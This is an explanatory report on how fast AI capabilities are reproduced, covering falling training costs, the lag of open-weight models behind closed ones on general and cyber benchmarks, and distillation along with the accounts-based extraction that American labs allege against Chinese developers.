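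The result then depends on r, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The older figures are at the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between 3 and 4, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 with post-training included. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

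Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He has little confidence in this estimate and says it might change from day to day. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so analysts often fit their trends to a handful of models. Some developers also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

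Ho also gives a good reason to doubt that training methods have been getting 10 times as efficient every year for long. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough for that. Better data probably explains part of the gain. In one older experiment, a model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate and took 3% of the compute to train.

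Those estimates cover only compute. The amount of compute a dollar buys also grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so the dollar cost falls faster than the compute required. The table applies both trends to a run that first cost $100 million.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost, with cheaper hardware | Cost after two years | Wait until the run costs $10 million |
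|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 times | $14.8 million | 29 months |
| 3 times | 3.9 times | $6.6 million | 20 months |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 13 times | $590,000 | 11 months |
| 50 times | 65 times | $24,000 | 7 months |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a two-year forecast, since it implies that a hobbyist could afford to reproduce a $100 million model. The second and third rows seem more reasonable, though even they differ by a factor of eleven after two years. All four rows leave out experiments, which may cost a newcomer several times as much as the final run.

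### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements save a larger share of the compute in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older network. The modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same result in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 operations. The paper attributes most of the progress in language models between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, both of which save more as runs grow.

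If this is right, part of what looked like steady progress in methods came from spending more on compute, and someone with a small budget benefits less from the same discoveries. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extends the trend to runs about 100,000 times as large. Ho takes the argument seriously but calls the extrapolation heroic.

Rates measured before 2026 may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analyses the figures OpenAI published in November. They measure the error OpenAI's base models make when predicting the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, this error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

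A forum user, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that the explanation is mundane. On this account, OpenAI had trouble scaling up its base models for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, this was a single jump, and the rate should come down again. Either way, the change is less useful for forecasting reproduction than it seems. Larger training runs reduce the error just as better methods do, so the figures don't show how much cheaper a fixed capability has become, and a new method lowers an imitator's costs only once the imitator has learned it.

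### Retraining GPT-2

People have been retraining GPT-2 for seven years, which makes it a convenient test of whether reproducing a model gets cheaper. In 2019 OpenAI trained it for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which rented for $8 an hour each, so the run cost about $43,000. In January 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy reported that he could beat GPT-2's score, averaged over 22 tests, in 3.04 hours on a single server with eight H100 chips, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is about 1/600 of the 2019 cost, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

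The cost kept falling. The leaderboard for nanochat, Karpathy's public training project, lists a time of 2.76 hours on 5 February. RepoPilot, a site that automatically summarises code repositories, lists a record of 1.65 hours on 14 March. At the same hourly price, the later run would cost about $40.

These prices are for a run that works the first time, using a recipe somebody else found. The $73 doesn't include Karpathy's labour, his failed experiments or those of the many people whose tricks he borrowed. A small model may also be a poor guide to the frontier if the biggest savings come with scale. The cost falls 2.5-fold a year and, by a separate estimate, the number of operations needed for GPT-2 falls 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Both rates are well below most estimates for larger models.

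A related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, shows where such savings come from. Volunteers compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100s in the least time. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. METR (2026) classified the records with the help of an AI coding agent. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas that began in the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. Most of the improvement was therefore available to anyone who read the literature and was willing to experiment.

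### Why the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs also help the leaders. Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of developer: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual with a small one. The large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. Later the company can afford to do the same, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large investor can train much better models with its budget, so the capability has spread to all three but the gap between them remains.

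The same formula gives the lag between a leader and a follower. If both use the same methods and the leader spends ten times as much, the follower can match the leader's model once the cost of training it has fallen tenfold. That takes 20 months if the cost falls by a factor of 3.9 a year and 11 months if it falls by a factor of 13. The lag stays constant as long as the ratio between their budgets does. If the leader triples its spending every year and the follower's spending stays flat, the lag grows by about five months a year, even at the faster rate.

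Followers may do better or worse than this, because Pilz and colleagues initially assume that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. In practice, the leaders find many improvements first and increasingly keep them secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Some leading companies also design their own chips, which they get earlier and more cheaply than outsiders do.

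Followers have some advantages. A company with less compute has more reason to try risky methods of saving it, and DeepSeek has developed several that other laboratories noticed. But Epoch AI points out that the leaders can read DeepSeek's papers too, and doubts that borrowed ideas alone can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

The leaders lose their advantage on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer helps much with that task, and everyone else has caught up. Some dangerous capabilities may also reach a point where further improvement matters little. A model that is good enough to help someone make a particular weapon remains dangerous after a better one exists, although defenders may be able to use the better one.

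### Can open recipes and AI agents replace skill?

Free tools had already reduced the skill needed to reproduce a model before GPT-3. A graduate student who replicated GPT-2 said that a high school student could do it with NVIDIA's Megatron code and enough money. Now nanochat includes a script that trains a GPT-2-level model from start to finish and lets the user talk to it, so reproduction at that level takes almost no skill.

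The Allen Institute for AI did something similar for much more recent models with Olmo 3, publishing the training data and code as well as the weights so that another team can study or repeat each stage. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, though some of this saving came from training on the outputs of other models. A team that starts from such a recipe avoids many mistakes, which means a lower K in Cottier's formula, but it still has to pay for the chips. It also can't learn from the recipe how to match the current frontier models, whose developers publish far less.

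AI agents can write code, run experiments and read the results, so they could in principle do the work of the missing engineers, but there is little public evidence that they do. Four of the 77 NanoGPT records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a human, and METR judged all four to be fairly shallow improvements. One agent, Station, did find that the training code was ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR warns against drawing strong conclusions from four cases, since most of the recent human records were no deeper. Nobody has published how much the agents' work cost, how closely people directed it or how many attempts failed. All four records also used special systems built by research teams, so they don't show what a beginner could do with an ordinary coding assistant.

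In July 2026 METR proposed a measure, the expenditure horizon, that expresses in dollars how cost-effective agents are at such problems. The Decoder reported that the first results on the NanoGPT speedrun were underwhelming but that the newest models could do better. Models have improved quickly since then, so the results may already understate what agents can do.

There is better evidence that agents help people who are already experts. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this plausibly means coding agents have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding tool merged work that would have taken very high effort rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about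 8% a year later. A follower can rent many of the same agents, which should help it reach a given capability sooner. But the leaders have more chips to run agents on and can use their own best models before anyone else, so agents may help more developers reach a given capability while leaving them further behind the frontier.

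## How long has reproduction taken in practice?

In the best-documented cases since 2020, another developer came close to matching a new capability four to seven months after its announcement. DeepMind took about seven months to pass GPT-3, academics also took about seven to approach AlphaFold 2, and DeepSeek took four months to approach OpenAI's o1. In 2026, an open-weight model came close to Claude Mythos Preview after about five months. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills. All these figures depend on what counts as close and which start date is used.

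### AlphaFold and o1

On 15 July 2021, *Science* published an academic team's paper on RoseTTAFold, a weaker reproduction of AlphaFold 2. The same day, DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's full method in *Nature* and let people download the weights, so biologists could copy the better model as soon as the reproduction was out.

Matching AlphaFold 2 took longer. DeepMind had not released its training code, so an academic project called OpenFold wrote its own training code, with DeepMind's paper and published code as a guide, and trained a model from random starting weights. OpenFold reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy in 2022, about a year and a half after DeepMind's first results.

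AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024 and also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described the method in detail but withheld the code. Instead, they offered a website with a daily limit on predictions. After scientists protested, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November, with weights for academics who applied.

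By then Baidu, ByteDance and the start-up Chai Discovery had released their own versions. Chai Discovery's came out in September, four months after AlphaFold 3. The company reported a 77% success rate on a standard test of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November under a licence that allows commercial use, unlike the licence for DeepMind's weights. Chai Discovery came closer to matching DeepMind's model in four months than RoseTTAFold's builders had in seven, probably because DeepMind's paper included step-by-step descriptions of the algorithms.

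OpenAI revealed much less about o1. When it released a preview on 12 September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning but hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek let people try an early version of its reasoning model 69 days later, and released the weights of the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1's lag at 130 days, the time between the o1 preview and R1's release.

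However, the full version of o1 only came out on 5 December, and DeepSeek reported that R1 equalled it on a mathematics competition (79.8% against 79.2%). Measured by that test, R1 was 46 days behind. DeepSeek can't have planned and trained R1 in that time, so it must have started before the full o1 was available. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would make R1 partly a case of distillation.

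### Claude Mythos Preview and its open rivals

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, calling it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) from start to finish on its own. Only selected partners got access, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say the company wanted to give defenders a head start before similar models spread. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

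Another closed laboratory, OpenAI, caught up almost immediately when it released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Mythos Preview was still ahead on some tests. OpenAI had clearly been working on something similar before Anthropic's announcement, as in the multiple discoveries that Cottier describes.

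Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expected open models to take longer. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week of the announcement, he said open models usually reproduce a closed laboratory's capability 6 to 18 months after the laboratory has it. He also guessed that running a model like Mythos might take around 100 H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, assuming it has eight trillion parameters. He warned readers not to treat these numbers as fact.

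Three open-weight models followed between June and August, all from Chinese companies. The table compares them with Mythos Preview on four tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The third test is Anthropic's internal benchmark of exploit development. PortBench, whose questions are secret, tests a model's ability to rewrite programs in a different programming language.

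| Test | Mythos Preview (April) | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 57% | 21% | 32% | 54% |
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | Reached step 11 on average | Reached step 17 on average, finished 1 of 10 attempts | – |
| Anthropic's exploit test | 6% | 0% | – | 4% |
| PortBench | 80% | 42% | – | – |

Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June and released the weights three days later, according to Willison. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It scored about the same as Mythos Preview on high-school mathematics competitions but only about half as high on PortBench.

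Kimi K3 did better, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best closed models. It achieved the most severe outcome on none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. It did complete The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which showed that it could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself. A newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

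Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, less than three weeks after the K3 weights came out. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safeguards. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model. By 17 September, CAISI had tested GLM-5.3 and ranked it first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

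In Anthropic's exploit test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 never succeeded. The test used 100 tasks, so if Anthropic ran each task once, GLM-5.3 succeeded four times and Mythos Preview six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, because it sells a competing closed model and had predicted this outcome when it limited the release of Mythos.

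Z.ai's own figures also suggest that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Different evaluators ran those tests, and their setups affect the results. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one. By August, Anthropic also had a stronger model, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% in Z.ai's comparison.

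Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a less favorable estimate, putting GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Counting back from the model's announcement in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Counting back from October gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

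The evidence was clearer for the next open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 23 October and released as open weights on 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a version of K3 with more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), published in December, found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest network.

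Open models have therefore probably matched Mythos Preview at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close when its weights appeared, nearly five months after Anthropic's announcement, and K3.1 Pro very likely reached that level within seven months. The comparison is indirect, because AISI used Mythos 5 and new tests, and it covers only cyber skills, so it doesn't show whether an open model has caught up on a test like PortBench. Lambert's guess about hardware was too high, at least for hacking, since GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the size he had in mind.

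### How far behind are open models?

Most published lags are measured backwards in time. Raschka, for example, starts from the day an open model's weights became public and counts the days back to when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Other analysts use different tests, dates and ways of deciding whether two models match.

| Analyst | Date | Basis of the comparison | Lag |
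|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Average on the same index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall capability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber capability | About 4 months |
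| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Nine tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Eight tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
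| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

The choice of test accounts for much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has at least four different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. That is the shortest lag the paper records. AISI found it five months behind on short cyber tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than a closed model that was already seven months old and had not been the best at hacking even when new. CAISI's overall estimate was eight months.

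Lags tend to be longer on longer and less familiar tasks. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on networks, where the model has to carry out a plan over many steps. But AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep working on a long task.

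### Tuning to public tests

Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that many companies buy data for the benchmarks where they lag. He thinks Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, probably cares slightly more about public scores than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because the scores affect its share price and help it raise money. He still considers GLM-5.3's scores genuine and calls Z.ai highly skilled.

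Tuning of this kind would explain why open models look almost twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. The gap was wider on PortBench, where they scored 42% and 61%.

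The private results have other possible explanations. Some testers keep their questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies, whose software bugs can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it checked the setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. Some supposedly private benchmarks may also favour closed models, because the developers of those models have had some access to the questions. The true lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer than public tests suggest, but it may not be twice as long.

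Old tests can hide a lag by leaving almost no room for a better model to score higher. On one mathematics competition, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore uses different benchmarks for different periods. This keeps the tests difficult but makes it harder to compare a lag from 2023 with one from 2026.

### Dates and trends

An open model's lag behind closed models grows by one day every day until a better open model comes out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed model it matched when Moonshot published its weights. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, though neither model had changed. If a new open leader appeared every 100 days, always 64 days behind at release, the lag would rise from 64 to 164 days before falling back, and would average 64 + 50 = 114 days. Figures measured on release day therefore make open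 models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

Backward-looking lags also leave out capabilities that no open model has matched yet. In July 2026, AISI could say how long open models had taken to reach the level of the February frontier, but it warned that its figures did not predict how long they would take to match Mythos Preview. After an unusually large jump, the lag can look short and stable for months because the jump isn't counted until an open model matches it.

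Analysts disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026, and in December it said the gap had broadly held. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. But in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

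The change in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four is too small to establish a trend. The average gap on its index rose from about 7 points to 8, and the uncertainty about a single model's score is larger than that rise. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 149.9, with a confidence interval from about 147.6 to 157.1.

Extending a trend line is risky even when the trend looks steady. In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take this forecast seriously. The average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same company.

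### Lags from task length

Some analysts compare the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. They convert the difference into time with the formula

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of task lengths)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies this approach to data from METR. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months and is 1.74 times what open models can handle, so the lag is 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. If closed models improved twice as fast, the same ratio would mean a lag of 2.2 months, even though open models would be no closer in ability.

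Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by task length and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Task length also doubled every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. But the result depends heavily on how many tokens a model may produce while it works. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million, the task length for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the same doubling rate, that increase equals ten months of progress, more than the entire lag. A comparison is fair only if both models have similar token limits, and the result may still differ at another limit.

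### Training time, launch delays and the choice to publish

An open-weight lag is the time until the first released reproduction. It depends on how long training took, whether distillation helped, when the follower chose to publish and how long the closed laboratory waited before launch, so none of these lags is simply the time it takes to train a model.

Suppose a closed laboratory has a capability on day 0 and launches it on day d. A follower has the same capability on day F and publishes the weights r days later. The measured lag is then

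L = F + r − d

For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the measured lag L is 64 days. Moonshot offered the model through its own service for 12 days before publishing the weights, so r is at least 12. The model matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, and outsiders don't know how long Anthropic had that model before launch. If Anthropic launched it immediately, Moonshot was at most 64 − 12 = 52 days behind. If Anthropic spent 90 days on testing, Moonshot could have been up to 64 + 90 − 12 = 142 days behind with the same measured lag.

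Lambert argues that d is large for American companies and that r is small for Chinese ones. He estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic typically take months. The Chinese developers can use those months to keep improving their scores. He thinks this difference in release time is probably the largest reason they stay close to the public frontier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally. His estimate of 6 to 18 months for open reproduction is longer than most of the lags in the table, partly because he starts counting while the model is still inside the closed laboratory.

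Mythos Preview shows how much the starting date can matter. Raschka excludes it because the public could not use it, so Raschka compares K3.1 Pro with a model released in September. Counting from April, when Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview, measures how long they had to fix their software. To measure how quickly a developer can imitate a launched product, the count should start at the launch, because the developer can't study the product's outputs before then.

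Companies' decisions about whether to publish weights can change the open-weight lag even when models are no harder or easier to train. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max private in May 2026, then reversed its policy for Qwen 3.8 Max in July. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, cited by Willison, suggested that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source may have influenced the company. If Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot all stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag would grow quickly, but those companies would still have the capabilities. The leading American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro.

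Lambert's explanation, that closed laboratories were ahead mainly in models they had not yet launched, can't account for everything, though. In mid-2026, open models also did worse on some tests than closed models that had already launched. GPT-5.5, on sale since April, scored 78% on PortBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 42%. Kimi K3 approached the leading public models on general benchmarks but did not achieve the most severe outcome on any ExploitBench task. Lambert himself suspects that GLM-5.3 is good at a narrower range of work than its closed rivals.

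However, a large gap on a hard test may not last long. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench. Two months later, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically on security tasks, scored 54%. A developer that concentrates on one skill can apparently catch up much faster than the broad indexes suggest.

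## Is training on another model's outputs copying or reproducing?

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a form of reproduction, because the student has its own weights and its developer never gets the teacher's. It makes reproduction faster and cheaper, since the teacher's answers replace data the developer would otherwise have to collect or work out. But the developer still needs chips, skilled staff and a model to train, and can collect new answers only while it has access to a teacher.

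### Matching probabilities or copying text

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. In classic distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match those probabilities. The developer runs both models on the same text, compares their predictions at each position, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

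L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's.

Suppose the text so far is "For breakfast she had" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| toast | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| cereal | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| fruit | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The loss is −(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 0.887. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would be 0.802, the lowest possible value, so training can lower it by at most 0.085. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, which makes the less likely words count for more. One common setting turns the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

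Someone who can only use the teacher through a chat service sees the word it outputs but not the probabilities. If the word is "toast", the student's loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693, and training on that example pushes the student towards "toast" alone. Over many samples, the teacher outputs "cereal" a fifth of the time and "fruit" a tenth of the time, and the average loss is again 0.887. Training on sampled text can therefore produce the same result as training on the probabilities, but it takes many more examples.

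Most of what people now call distillation works this way. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes it as training on synthetic data, and notes that the classic method isn't possible through closed developers' services, which don't reveal enough. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* adds that the text is very hard to learn from unless it includes the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. This gives closed developers a motive to hide the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. Google stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning, probably for the same reason.

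### What the student's developer still needs

The developer starts with a base model, which it has trained or downloaded, and gathers questions to put to the teacher. Lambert says that a typical collection has about a million questions and that finding good ones is now often the hardest part, especially when each needs a simulated environment for later training. The developer then filters the teacher's answers and trains the student to predict them token by token, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

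Choosing a teacher is also difficult. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers makes the student worse, and they don't fully understand why. Teams that publish their whole method, including the Olmo 3 team, have struggled to switch to the strongest available models as teachers, and a smaller teacher sometimes works better.

Supervised fine-tuning is only the start of post-training. To make a good agent, the developer also needs reinforcement learning, and the attempts it rewards have to come from the student model itself, because the training is meant to correct the student's own mistakes. Interconnects says generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. A follower still needs that compute even if it buys another model's text.

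### How much ability gets across

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its factual accuracy, except on tasks the training data covered heavily. The paper concluded that open developers would gain more by building better base models.

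DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, when it used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models, including four based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It used about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI puts at around 4 billion tokens, or 27 times as many as the largest 2023 experiment. In the table, AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for each token.

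| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student got 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% of it on AIME and GPQA. The smallest student did well on MATH and badly on everything else. Its GPQA score in the table, 33.8%, is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Anyone who looked only at MATH would think that distillation had transferred nearly all of R1's ability to a model that runs on a phone.

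The student models probably did better than those of 2023 because their base models were stronger and R1's text included long worked solutions. The Qwen models were already good at mathematics before they were trained on that text, so some of the ability shown in the table did not come from R1.

Epoch AI converted such scores into a compute saving by estimating how much more pre-training a model would need to do as well without a teacher. The estimate was several times more for GPQA but hundreds of times or more for MATH, which makes both figures hard to trust as a general measure. OpenAI's "mini" models, smaller versions distilled from its main ones, offer a broader comparison. They plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the originals. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on tests that need a lot of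 factual knowledge.

From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed to reach broadly similar ability several-fold. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, which is roughly the gap between the leaders' budgets and the followers'. It would also be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities.

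A threefold saving would still matter a lot. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, costs would only have to fall by a factor of 3.3 instead of 10. That would cut the wait from 20 months to about 11 if costs fall by a factor of 3.9 a year, and from 11 months to under 6 if they fall by a factor of 13. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of distillation, because analysts estimated those yearly rates partly from models that were trained on other models' text, so the rates already include some of the saving.

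### What American companies allege

American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models since early 2025, when OpenAI complained about DeepSeek. The accusations became much more specific in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it doesn't sell access to in China. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints the same month.

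In June, Anthropic told U.S. lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million further exchanges, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company accused | Anthropic's disclosure | Period of the activity | Exchanges attributed |
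|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
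| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their totals would count some exchanges twice. The totals also aren't counts of training examples. Anthropic says, for instance, that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

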